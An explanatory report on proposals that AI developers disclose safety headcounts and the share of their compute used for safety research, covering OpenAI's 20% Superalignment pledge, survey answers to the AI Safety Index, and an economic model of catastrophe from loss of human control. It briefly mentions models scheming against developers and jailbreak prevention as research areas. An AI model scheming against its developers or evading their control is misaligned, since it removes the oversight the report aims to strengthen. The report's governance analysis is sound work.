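# Requiring AI developers to disclose safety staffing and compute spent on safety

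## What developers would publish, and why

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish a good deal about what their models can do and how they tested them, but far less about how they divide their resources between making models more powerful and making them safe. Researchers and advocacy groups have asked them to help fill this gap by disclosing how many people work on safety research and what share of the company's computing power that research uses.

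### The two figures

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, study and run AI models, usually measured in hours of use of a standard chip. Some of it serves customers, and much of the rest goes to capabilities work, the research and training that make models more powerful. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems controllable, understandable or less dangerous. Experts disagree about what counts as safety research because a lot of work is mixed-purpose. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Developers also run safeguards on models in use, such as classifiers that detect misuse. Safeguards use more compute as customer traffic grows, even without new research, so a disclosure should list them separately.

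The unit for staff is the technical FTE, one full-time equivalent researcher or research engineer. Two engineers who each spend half their week on safety research count as one. Lawyers, policy staff and communications staff do not count.

The compute figure is the safety share, which is safety compute divided by a stated total over a stated period. It depends on what the developer counts as safety compute, which total it uses and which period it covers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities work, 4% for research with minimal effect on capabilities, and 4% for safeguard classifiers. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If the research with minimal effect on capabilities counts as safety research, the company could truthfully publish any of three safety shares. Safety research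 is 4% of all compute, or 5.9% of R&D compute, which excludes customers, safeguards and idle chips. Safety research and safeguards together are 8% of all compute.

The period a disclosure covers matters because a developer's total compute grows so fast. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If a company's compute doubles at that pace, a safety team with a fixed number of chips falls from 5% of the total in January to 2.5% in July. Periods also vary widely. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute ran over four years, while Anthropic's September 2026 estimate of about 6% of research compute covers a single week.

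### Who has asked for them

The request for staff numbers comes mainly from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) is one of a series in which outside experts grade companies. The survey behind the grades includes a question on safety staffing, which companies can decline to answer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that five of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition completed the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

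The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, has made the fullest request for compute figures. Its researcher Eli Lifland wants companies to report regularly how they use their compute and to have outside auditors check the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents this as a first step toward slowing AI development, an aim that not everyone who wants the figures will share.

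An earlier effort to track companies graded their safety research without using figures for safety staffing or compute. Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch in April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) describes it as a collection of actions that companies could take, with an evaluation of how some companies were doing. Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, and the July 2025 version (AI Lab Watch, 2025) graded seven companies in seven weighted categories. "Boosting safety research" carried 14% of the total weight, behind risk assessment at 27% and preventing models from scheming against their developers at 21%. According to the category's description, companies should do safety research aimed at extreme risks, publish it, mentor outside researchers and give them deep access to models, but the description doesn't specify a headcount or an amount of compute.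 Anthropic scored 68% in the category, Google DeepMind 56%, OpenAI 37% and xAI zero.

Those scores measure visible output and help to outsiders, not resources. Stein-Perlman said that the scores and weights are largely judgment calls and that some important variables are hard to measure. The site has not been maintained since September 2025.

### Reasons for disclosure, and objections

The most obvious reason to publish is that a promise about resources means little if nobody outside the company can check it. A company that pledges a fifth of its compute to safety can fall short for years without anyone noticing, unless it publishes both its safety compute and its total compute. Stein-Perlman made the general point in an AI Lab Watch post on company commitments that a lab that takes a good action should announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate that it is doing so. The lab then gets credit,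 and others may follow.

How a developer allocates staff and compute also shows its priorities in a way that its statements cannot. Every leading developer says that it takes safety seriously, which it can do without committing any resources. Compute is scarce, so chip time used for safety research can't be used to earn revenue or improve the next model. Without figures on allocation, outsiders rely on weak proxies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. But companies choose what to publish, and a field-wide proportion reveals almost nothing about any one company.

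A series of figures over time is more useful than a single figure. If a developer keeps its definitions fixed, its board, investors and the public can see whether the share of staff and compute devoted to safety falls as the company grows or in the months before a big launch. Comparing companies is harder because they may define safety research differently, so trends within a company are more reliable than rankings between companies.

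Disclosure also has a more practical use, because a legislator who wants to require a 10% share for safety needs to know whether companies now stand at 2% or 12%. Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in the blog edition of the reallocation proposal that later regulation would be faster to write and more workable if companies had already built and stress-tested a reporting process. Disclosure is useful even to readers who doubt that any minimum is a good idea, because the figures could show that one is unnecessary.

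Compute and staff are inputs, however, and a company can spend heavily on safety research and learn little. Even the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls limits based on compute an imperfect proxy and favors having independent assessors estimate the risk that each company creates. But it also acknowledges that such estimates rest on judgment, and that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. Chip hours are easier to verify. It is therefore reasonable to treat a sharp fall in the safety share as a warning that deserves an explanation, but not to take much reassurance from a high share.

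Some good safety research also needs very little compute. Theoretical work may need almost none, and a careful test of one model's behavior can use a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run. Bengio and colleagues write that the open safety problems need dedicated research and engineering, and that companies cannot solve them simply by using more computing power to train bigger models. Other research programs need a lot of compute, as the AI Futures Project notes, either for large experiments or for monitoring models as they run. This variation is a good reason to ask for staff and compute figures together. A company with 200 technical FTEs on safety and a small safety share of compute may have chosen methods that need little compute, or may be giving its researchers too little. Outsiders could not tell which from the two figures alone, but they would know what to ask the company.

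Companies will object that the figures are commercially sensitive, and this concern is reasonable. A jump in R&D compute could tip off rivals that a large training run is under way. The AI Futures Project itself thinks companies are unlikely to share their allocation unilaterally, because it is not in their competitive interest. Lifland responds that public release is ideal, but the essential part is that an auditor verifies the records. Publishing a percentage would also reveal less than publishing a count of chips. Outsiders can already work out some information about compute allocation. Using the financial statements that Anthropic filed to sell shares, Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

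The hardest objection to answer is that companies would relabel their work. Once outsiders judge a company by the share of its staff and compute devoted to safety, the easiest way to raise that share is to count mixed-purpose projects as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary around capabilities work is too fuzzy for a perfect test. They want a definition that holds up when companies reframe their activities, and they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else. That makes the safety share harder to inflate, but it undercounts some honest safety research.

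The AI Futures Project would instead reduce the incentive to label capabilities work as safety work. It would require companies to publish the results, and most of the code, of any work they count toward a required safety share. A company that counted capabilities work would then pay for all of the research and give its competitors the benefit. The drawback is that researchers might keep their best production code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the experiments less relevant to real models.

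### Proposals for a required minimum

People can support requiring AI developers to disclose how much compute they use for safety research without supporting a required minimum. A disclosure rule would let a company use 1% of its compute for safety research as long as it reported the figure. A minimum higher than that would put the company in violation and give it more reason to relabel other work as safety research.

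In the best-known call for a minimum, Bengio and colleagues ask major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Their topics include understanding the inner workings of models, reducing bias, and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks. A company could meet this target with a much smaller safety share in the sense used here, because the target covers more topics and an R&D budget includes salaries as well as chips.

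The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend around 5% of their compute on safety research at first, rising to perhaps 25% once the publication rules work. The starting share is low enough that little harm would follow if companies used it for capabilities work instead. At the higher share, companies would also have to use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, leaving about 5% for capabilities work. Most of the slowdown would come from this limit on capabilities compute rather than from the safety research itself.

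A forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), makes a smaller demand. It ties the minimum to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score and on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is the midpoint of the 20–30% of capital costs that, according to the post, nuclear plants often spend on safety. The post also assumes that every five points on the index double the danger, so a model at 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous as one at 169. ptd calls this assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and says 25% is obviously not enough. Reactor costs are weak evidence of how much compute AI safety needs. The post's useful idea is to make the requirement grow with capability instead of with time.

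### Gan's model of moving compute to safety

None of these proposals derives its percentage from an estimate of what extra safety compute would achieve. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to model that effect. In Gan's model, a single developer devotes 50% of its compute to capabilities work, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The model covers 18 months, from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

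Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which scales down the danger in every later month:

monthly hazard = (risk at the current capability level + risk from advancing) × *e*^(−*S*)

The total hazard over the whole period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to ½ + ½√(*s*/5%), where *s* is the share of all compute that goes to safety research. At the starting share of 5%, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

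Gan then lets a regulator take compute from customers, provided they lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Capabilities work keeps its half of the compute, so no model is delayed. Spending that budget evenly raises the safety share to 14.8% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Spending it early lowers the probability further, because knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger in every later month. A plan that gives safety 25.8% of compute for roughly the first twelve months and 5% afterwards lowers it to 52.1%. The best plan that Gan found gives safety more than a third of compute at first, then gradually steps that share down, which lowers the probability to 51%. If the probability starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Timing therefore matters in designing a disclosure, because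 a single average for the whole period would hide most of the difference between these plans.

The percentages deserve little weight. Gan took the 75% from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause would cut the danger to 40%. The benefit of safety research is therefore largely an assumption. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a variant of the model where it persists, splitting the same budget evenly leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

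A regulator would need to know how a developer divides all its compute, not just the safety share, because Gan finds that the best source of extra safety compute depends on how much capabilities work already uses. Above a research share of about 64%, slowing that work sacrifices less than taking compute from customers. Reporting on mixed-purpose work would also help, since a regulator would gain more from learning in advance whether safety research also speeds up capabilities than from learning whether it is unusually unproductive. All of this assumes that the regulator can observe how a developer uses its compute and enforce a split, but Gan points out that developers do not yet keep the accounts such an audit would need.

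### What the law requires now

The two main sets of rules for frontier developers do not require them to publish either figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to disclose how many people work on safety research or how much compute that research uses.

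The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models write a safety framework, send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents. The code comes closer than SB 53 to covering safety resources, because these signatories also commit to giving the staff who manage risk adequate people, money and compute. But it doesn't set an amount or require them to publish one. The code also has developers record how much compute they used to train each model, but that figure doesn't show how compute was split between safety and capabilities.

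Both sets of rules are based on documents that companies had already begun to write. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, observe that new legislation increasingly builds such frameworks into reporting requirements. Industry proposals were similar. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for a public framework, a published summary of each model's tests and a ban on false statements about compliance. It did not mention staff numbers or safety compute. The company wanted requirements to stay light because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026 provides for internal safety teams and independent auditors but, as Gan notes, does not set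 an amount of compute for safety research.

Publishing the figures may not require a new law. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including a compute disclosure in the framework that SB 53 already requires them to publish. The statute forbids large developers to make materially false statements about their compliance with that framework, so a misleading number could carry a penalty. They see this as a stopgap and want the disclosure moved as soon as possible to financial filings or a dedicated regulation, where the liability would be heavier.

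## Defining the share of compute: OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to a new group, the Superalignment team. This is the best-known compute commitment by any AI developer. The team had four years to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than any human. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. More than three years later, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping its promise, partly because it has released no figures and partly because the promise could mean several very different amounts.

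### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. At the top, the company wrote that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for solving superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Someone who read only the opening would assume that the new team would get all the compute, but under the later version any team working on superintelligence alignment could use some of it.

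Neither version covers safety research in general. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation.

Later that month, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had on order. That made the pledged amount larger than a fifth of the chips then running, but later orders would not add to it. Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep roughly the same proportion as it acquired more compute. Leike said that depended on how things went, and that the team might need much less than the pledged amount, or a lot more, in which case it would have to ask for more.

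Leike said that OpenAI chose 20% because it wanted a number large enough to show it was serious, and that the pledge was plausibly bigger than all other investments in alignment combined. A much larger number could have made people doubt that OpenAI would still be able to train frontier models. The figure did not come from an estimate of what the research required. The team had only about 20 people, but its plan depended heavily on compute because it wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it at a huge scale.

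The pledge won OpenAI credit immediately. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz was deeply skeptical of the research plan but called the pledge "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower".

### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team. Goldman (2024), citing a Bloomberg report, noted that the company folded the team's work into its wider research.

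A few days later Fortune published the most detailed account of the team's compute, Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), which drew on about half a dozen anonymous sources. They said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that the team's budget never came close to 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Five sources said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

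The refused requests are more informative than the low share, because a team can use little compute simply because it has not yet found good experiments to run. Leike had told Filan that OpenAI still had a lot of work to do on how to spend the compute wisely. But he had also expected to get more than the pledged amount if the team had a good use for it. According to Kahn's sources, the team could not get even the pledged amount when it asked. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

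Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said that it had between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation for The New Yorker, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic. Leike also told the reporters that the announcement had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so OpenAI benefited from the pledge whether or not it delivered the compute.

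A researcher on the team told The New Yorker that most of the team's compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money. Disclosing only the number of chips doesn't show such differences in quality. Suppose a company has 1,000 new chips and 1,000 old ones, and each new chip does three times as much work as an old one. A safety team with 200 old chips has 10% of the chips but only 5% of the compute.

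Disbanding the team does not prove that OpenAI cut its safety research. Several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the team apart from other researchers may have been a mistake, partly because separation can create an us-versus-them dynamic. But the reorganization made the pledge harder to track, because there was no longer a single team whose budget could be compared with it.

None of these sources gives a complete account. Team members knew what they had asked for, what they received and which chips they used. They were less likely to know OpenAI's total, which included chips that had not yet arrived, or how much compute other teams were using for alignment. OpenAI's executives could have found out all of this, but they released no numbers. Because the team was small, the two articles may share sources, so the 2026 figure may not independently confirm the 2024 account.

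### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking if so, or to give the percentage it was actually dedicating if not.

The senators' questions had two weaknesses. They left out the words "secured to date", which changed the pledge from a fixed amount of compute to a share of all the compute OpenAI owned. They also asked for a percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to keep its promise, so the company could avoid giving one by saying that it did. A disclosure questionnaire should ask for the percentage in either case.

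NDTV (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, did answer yes. Kwon wrote that the company had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". He added that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". Altman repeated the point on X the next day but described the pledge as "at least 20% of the computing resources", again omitting that it covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

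Kwon was right that the 2023 announcement did not clearly reserve all the compute for one team. But Kwon's version also widened the pledge's purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety. Leike had told Filan that the work of aligning OpenAI's existing models had moved to other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people. Much of that work is mixed-purpose. If all of it counts as AI safety, OpenAI might meet the 20% pledge with very little research on superintelligence. Kwon also replaced "four years" with "multi-year", which removed the deadline.

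The team's former members and Kwon could all be telling the truth if the team had 1–2% of OpenAI's compute while the company as a whole spent far more on work it classed as safety. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what it has counted toward the pledge, but it does not appear to have done so. The original four years run until July 2027. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring requires about 20% extra compute, a figure unrelated to the pledge.

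### How much compute 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

The confusion arises because "compute secured" describes a stock of chips, while researchers use chips over time. Using a fifth of the chips for four years takes four times as much compute as spreading a fifth of the chips' output from one year over four years. Both readings fit OpenAI's wording. Many people also understood the pledge as a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have, including chips it had not yet ordered. Tech Brew, for instance, described it in 2026 as a fifth of the company's computing power.

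These interpretations give very different amounts for a hypothetical company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its compute every year, for a four-year total of 4,000 units.

| Meaning of "20%" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original stock, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
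| 20% of the original stock in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's actual compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| All the company's compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 | 100% |

The company could describe any of the first three rows as "20% of our compute", although the largest amount is 40 times the smallest. Faster growth widens the gap. If the company's compute quadrupled every year, roughly the pace Gan reports for Anthropic, its four-year total would be 8,500 units, and the smallest version of the pledge would be 0.24% of that total.

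Growth in compute also makes it easy to delay. Suppose the company owes its safety researchers 20 units in total and gives them one unit in each of the first three years. It can supply the remaining 17 units in the fourth year with 0.6% of that year's compute. The researchers would have had almost no compute for three years, even though early safety compute does the most good in Gan's model.

The example also shows why The New Yorker's figure is hard to interpret. In the second year, a company that spreads the original 20% evenly gives safety 5 units out of 300, or 1.7% of its compute. A team with 1–2% of the company's compute could therefore be on schedule under the smallest version of the pledge or far behind, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without knowing how fast the company's compute grew. The New Yorker's account also uses a different denominator from Kahn's. Its sources compared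 the team's compute with the company's compute in general, whereas Kahn's sources compared it with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

Counting chips on order changes the result again. If the company had already ordered the chips that would take it to 300 units in the second year, its stock under Leike's definition would be 300 units instead of 100. Safety would then get a fifth of that, 60 units, spread over four years, or 1.5% of the total. A company that wants outsiders to be able to check its promise would have to disclose its orders as well as its working chips, or leave orders out of the calculation.

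### What a commitment must specify

A company first has to say who will receive the compute. A promise to a named team is easy to check while the team exists, but it becomes meaningless if the company disbands it, as OpenAI did within a year. Promising compute to a type of work avoids this problem, but it lets the company count more kinds of work toward the promise. It is safer to promise compute to a type of work and list the teams that use it, so that outsiders notice when the list changes.

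The commitment should also define eligible work and give examples of what does not count. OpenAI's pledge was for superintelligence alignment, but a year later the company described it as a pledge for AI safety. A written definition would have made that change obvious. In its definition, a company should explain how it treats mixed-purpose work and whether safeguards count. It should also specify whether it is promising to offer compute or to use it, because a team can be allocated a lot of compute but use little of it or lend its chips to other teams.

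The company can use either all its compute or only its R&D compute as the denominator, as long as it says which and measures old and new chips in the same unit. It can also legitimately promise a fixed amount, which lets researchers plan ahead. But it should then state that amount in chip hours instead of as a percentage, because many people will assume that an amount given as a percentage grows with the company.

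The schedule should set a minimum for each quarter or year, since a total for the whole period lets the company leave nearly all the compute to the end. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, so a quarterly minimum would have matched its budgeting.

OpenAI set no dates for reporting on the compute it had pledged. Leike accepted that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its four-year research goal, but the public first learned about the compute shortage when he resigned, ten months after the pledge. The company should publish its figures on fixed dates, even when it has missed its target.

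Finally, the commitment should name who will verify the figures. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and outsiders should not have to depend on employees taking that risk. In 2023 Leike told Filan that a safety audit of an AI system needs to be independent of the lab that built it, because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. The same problem arises when a company decides which of its own projects count as safety research.

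A company could cover all six points in a short paragraph. With 10% purely as an example, it might read:

> In every quarter of 2027 and 2028, we will use at least 10% of our R&D compute, measured in hours of a standard chip, for safety research as defined in the attached list. Work by any team can count, but safeguards and the training of commercial models do not count. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, we will publish the percentage and the teams that used the compute. The outside auditor named in the list will check both against our records.

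## Counting safety staff

A headcount should be easier to disclose than a share of compute, because every company already knows whom it employs and on which team. Yet only two companies have given a number in any of the four editions of the AI Safety Index. Neither is Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the three companies that reviewers have graded highest in every edition.

### The survey question and the answers

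The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes the survey questions and the companies' answers. The Institute asks each company to list the teams that focus mainly on technical AI safety research, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or testing for dangerous capabilities. The company should give each team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff. The mission should distinguish immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions, from forward-looking research, such as deliberately training misaligned models to study them. Each person counts once, in their primary team.

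In the first survey, for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), companies had to give the size of every safety team, including trust and safety, and the rough percentage of technical staff who worked on one. Later editions narrowed the question to research teams and dropped the percentage, so a reader who gets a headcount can no longer tell from the survey what share of technical staff it represents.

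| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 50 | "Company confidential" | 20–30 | "10+" |
| xAI | No team yet | 4 | Blank | No survey response |
| OpenAI | Declined | Research areas, no number | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Anthropic | Sent links | No survey response | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
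| Google DeepMind | Sent links | No survey response | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | Sent links | No survey response | No survey response | Named teams, no number |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral joined the Index later and have never completed the survey.

Z.ai's figures for safety staff fell sharply, but this may reflect either cuts or stricter counting because each figure covers different people. Of the 50 in 2024, 48 worked on content security, one on network security and one on compliance. The company also gave 50 as its number of cybersecurity experts, so it apparently used the same people to answer two questions. The 20–30 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Much of post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a model behaves, makes the model more useful rather than safer. The "10+" covers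 a single Safety Center that works on product safety, and it could mean 11 people or 40.

The 2024 answers also include a figure of 5% for the share of technical staff on safety teams. This figure is presumably Z.ai's, since xAI had no safety team. If so, Z.ai had about 1,000 technical staff, and nearly all of the 5% worked on content security.

xAI gave the most precise answer of any company in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition. It had three people on a team that combined forward-looking research with classifiers and jailbreak prevention, and one on product safety. Even this doesn't reveal how much forward-looking research xAI did, because the three may have spent most of their time on the product. A year later the Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

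OpenAI's latest answer lists two leaders and eight subteams or projects, one more than in the winter edition. Anthropic lists alignment science, interpretability, safeguards, a "frontier red team" that looks for dangerous capabilities, "and more". These lists would help outsiders notice if a team disappeared, but they don't give team sizes, so a subteam could have two people or 50.

Google DeepMind's answer is blank in the last two editions, even though the company returned the survey. The Summer 2026 table has at least one apparent layout error, in which an answer about Google's Gemini model also appears in OpenAI's column, so the blank doesn't establish that DeepMind refused to answer.

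Companies lose little by leaving their number of safety staff out of the survey. Reviewers grade them on 37 indicators, which include whether a company engages with the survey but not how many safety staff it has. The Institute instead measures safety research by counting publications relevant to extreme risks. From 2023 to May 2026, it counts 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, and none for xAI or Z.ai, the only two companies that have given a headcount. Readers therefore cannot use the Index to compare a company's published safety research with the number of people who produced it. The survey's section on safety teams also has no question about what share of compute those teams use. The Institute could fix much of this by asking for both figures and grading companies on whether they provide them.

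### Other public counts

Most other numbers come from current or former employees. The best-known count is from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project. He told Fortune in August 2024 that 14 of about 30 researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, had left OpenAI that year. The Future of Life Institute cites his count. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, left soon afterwards, and OpenAI disbanded his team too.

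Kokotajlo's count is useful evidence that OpenAI lost many experienced people quickly. It is weaker evidence of how many safety researchers remained, because it relies on one person's judgment of who worked on AGI safety and leaves out new hires. The total depends heavily on who is included. By Jan Leike's count a year earlier, OpenAI had about 20 safety researchers if only the Superalignment team counted, and probably more than 120 if the staff aligning its existing models did too.

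The same 2024 edition reports that Google DeepMind had between 30 and 50 staff on its team focused on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The team itself provided the figure, so it is better informed than an outside guess. But the top of the range is two-thirds higher than the bottom, so the team's size could change a lot and still fall within it.

Company filings may become a better source of totals. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public. US securities rules require companies making such an offering to state how many people they employ if that is material to investors, but not how many work on safety. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Delaware law requires such corporations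 to report to stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their purpose. A count of safety researchers would fit well in that report, though the law doesn't require companies to include one.

### Why honest counts differ

The survey's examples are open to broad interpretation. Its list of product safety work includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and is used for safety and other purposes. A company could follow the instructions and still count much of its post-training staff as safety staff, as Z.ai seems to have done in late 2025.

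Some research teams are hard to classify even with a good definition of safety staff. Anthropic describes its Societal Impacts group as a technical research team that explores how people use AI in the real world, working closely with the policy and safeguards teams. The group's findings may expose misuse, or they may be closer to economics. If a company publishes a list of the teams it counts, with a line on what each one does, readers who disagree can subtract a team.

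People with two roles cause a different problem, because the survey combines two ways of counting. It asks for full-time equivalents, which divide a person's time, but also tells companies to assign each person to one primary team. Suppose ten engineers spend 60% of their time on safety research and 40% on training new models. They count as ten by team but six by time. If the proportions are reversed, they count as zero by team and four by time. Counting by team is easier to check, since an outsider can compare the number with personnel records, while estimates of time depend on memory and let managers round up. The headline figure should therefore count people by primary team, and a separate line can estimate the time that other staff contribute.

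That rule can produce misleading counts when a company reorganizes. If a company dissolves a safety team of 25 and moves everyone into product groups, its safety headcount falls by 25 even if they all continue the same research. Renaming a product team as a safety team would raise the count without changing the work. When OpenAI folded its Superalignment team into its wider research, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the team's safety work continued. After a reorganization, a company should report how many of the team's former members still work mainly on safety research, how many do something else and how many have left.

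Temporary and outside researchers can also distort the figure. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays people to work on safety questions for four months with mentors from the company. Thirty fellows would equal ten full-time researchers over a year, but a count on a single day could include all 30 or none. Averaging the count over the year avoids this problem. Grants are harder to include because they pay for research by people outside the company's headcount. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, and Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5–15 million a year. A disclosure should list such grants separately, in dollars.

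A stable headcount can also hide a loss of experience. If 14 members of a 30-person team leave and the company replaces them with new graduates, the team may take years to recover. Companies could report how many of their safety researchers have worked on safety for more than two years. In a team as small as xAI's was in 2025, that would reveal information about individuals, so very small teams should be exempt.

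AI agents now do some safety research, so headcount is a less complete measure of effort. One of OpenAI's subteams is called "Automating Alignment". The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, in its safety policy, expects AI systems to do much of the work behind its risk assessments. A team of 20 people with thousands of agents might get more done than a team of 60 without them. It makes more sense to count only people as staff and include the agents' work in the compute figure than to convert agents into full-time equivalents. There is no accepted conversion rate, and a company could raise its total by running more copies. The number of people would still matter, since someone has to choose the questions and check the agents' results.

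### How the definition changes the result

Suppose company A has 1,000 technical staff. Forty do forward-looking safety research, 60 work on product safety, and 50 handle security and respond to misuse. Company B is the same size but has 20, 30 and 50 people in those roles.

| Who counts as safety staff | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking research only | 40 (4%) | 20 (2%) |
| Forward-looking research and product safety | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
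| Both of these, plus security and misuse response | 150 (15%) | 100 (10%) |

Company A has at least as many people as company B in every role. But if A uses the narrowest definition and B the broadest, A will report that 4% of its staff work on safety and B will report 10%, without either saying anything false. A ranking based on these percentages would put B ahead because of its broader definition.

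The percentage of staff who work on safety also depends on whom the company includes in the total. AI companies often use "technical staff" for almost everyone who writes code, including people who build products and run data centers. If company A has 2,500 employees, and only 400 of its technical staff are researchers or research engineers, its 40 forward-looking safety researchers make up 10% of that group but 1.6% of the workforce. A company should publish the number of people as well as the percentage, and say exactly whom the total includes.

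### A breakdown that readers can compare

The three roles should appear separately, because readers disagree about which of them count as safety research and can then apply one definition to every company. Each row should also show how the number changed during the year. For company A, the table might look like this:

| Role | Start of year | Hired | Moved in | Left company | Moved out | End of year |
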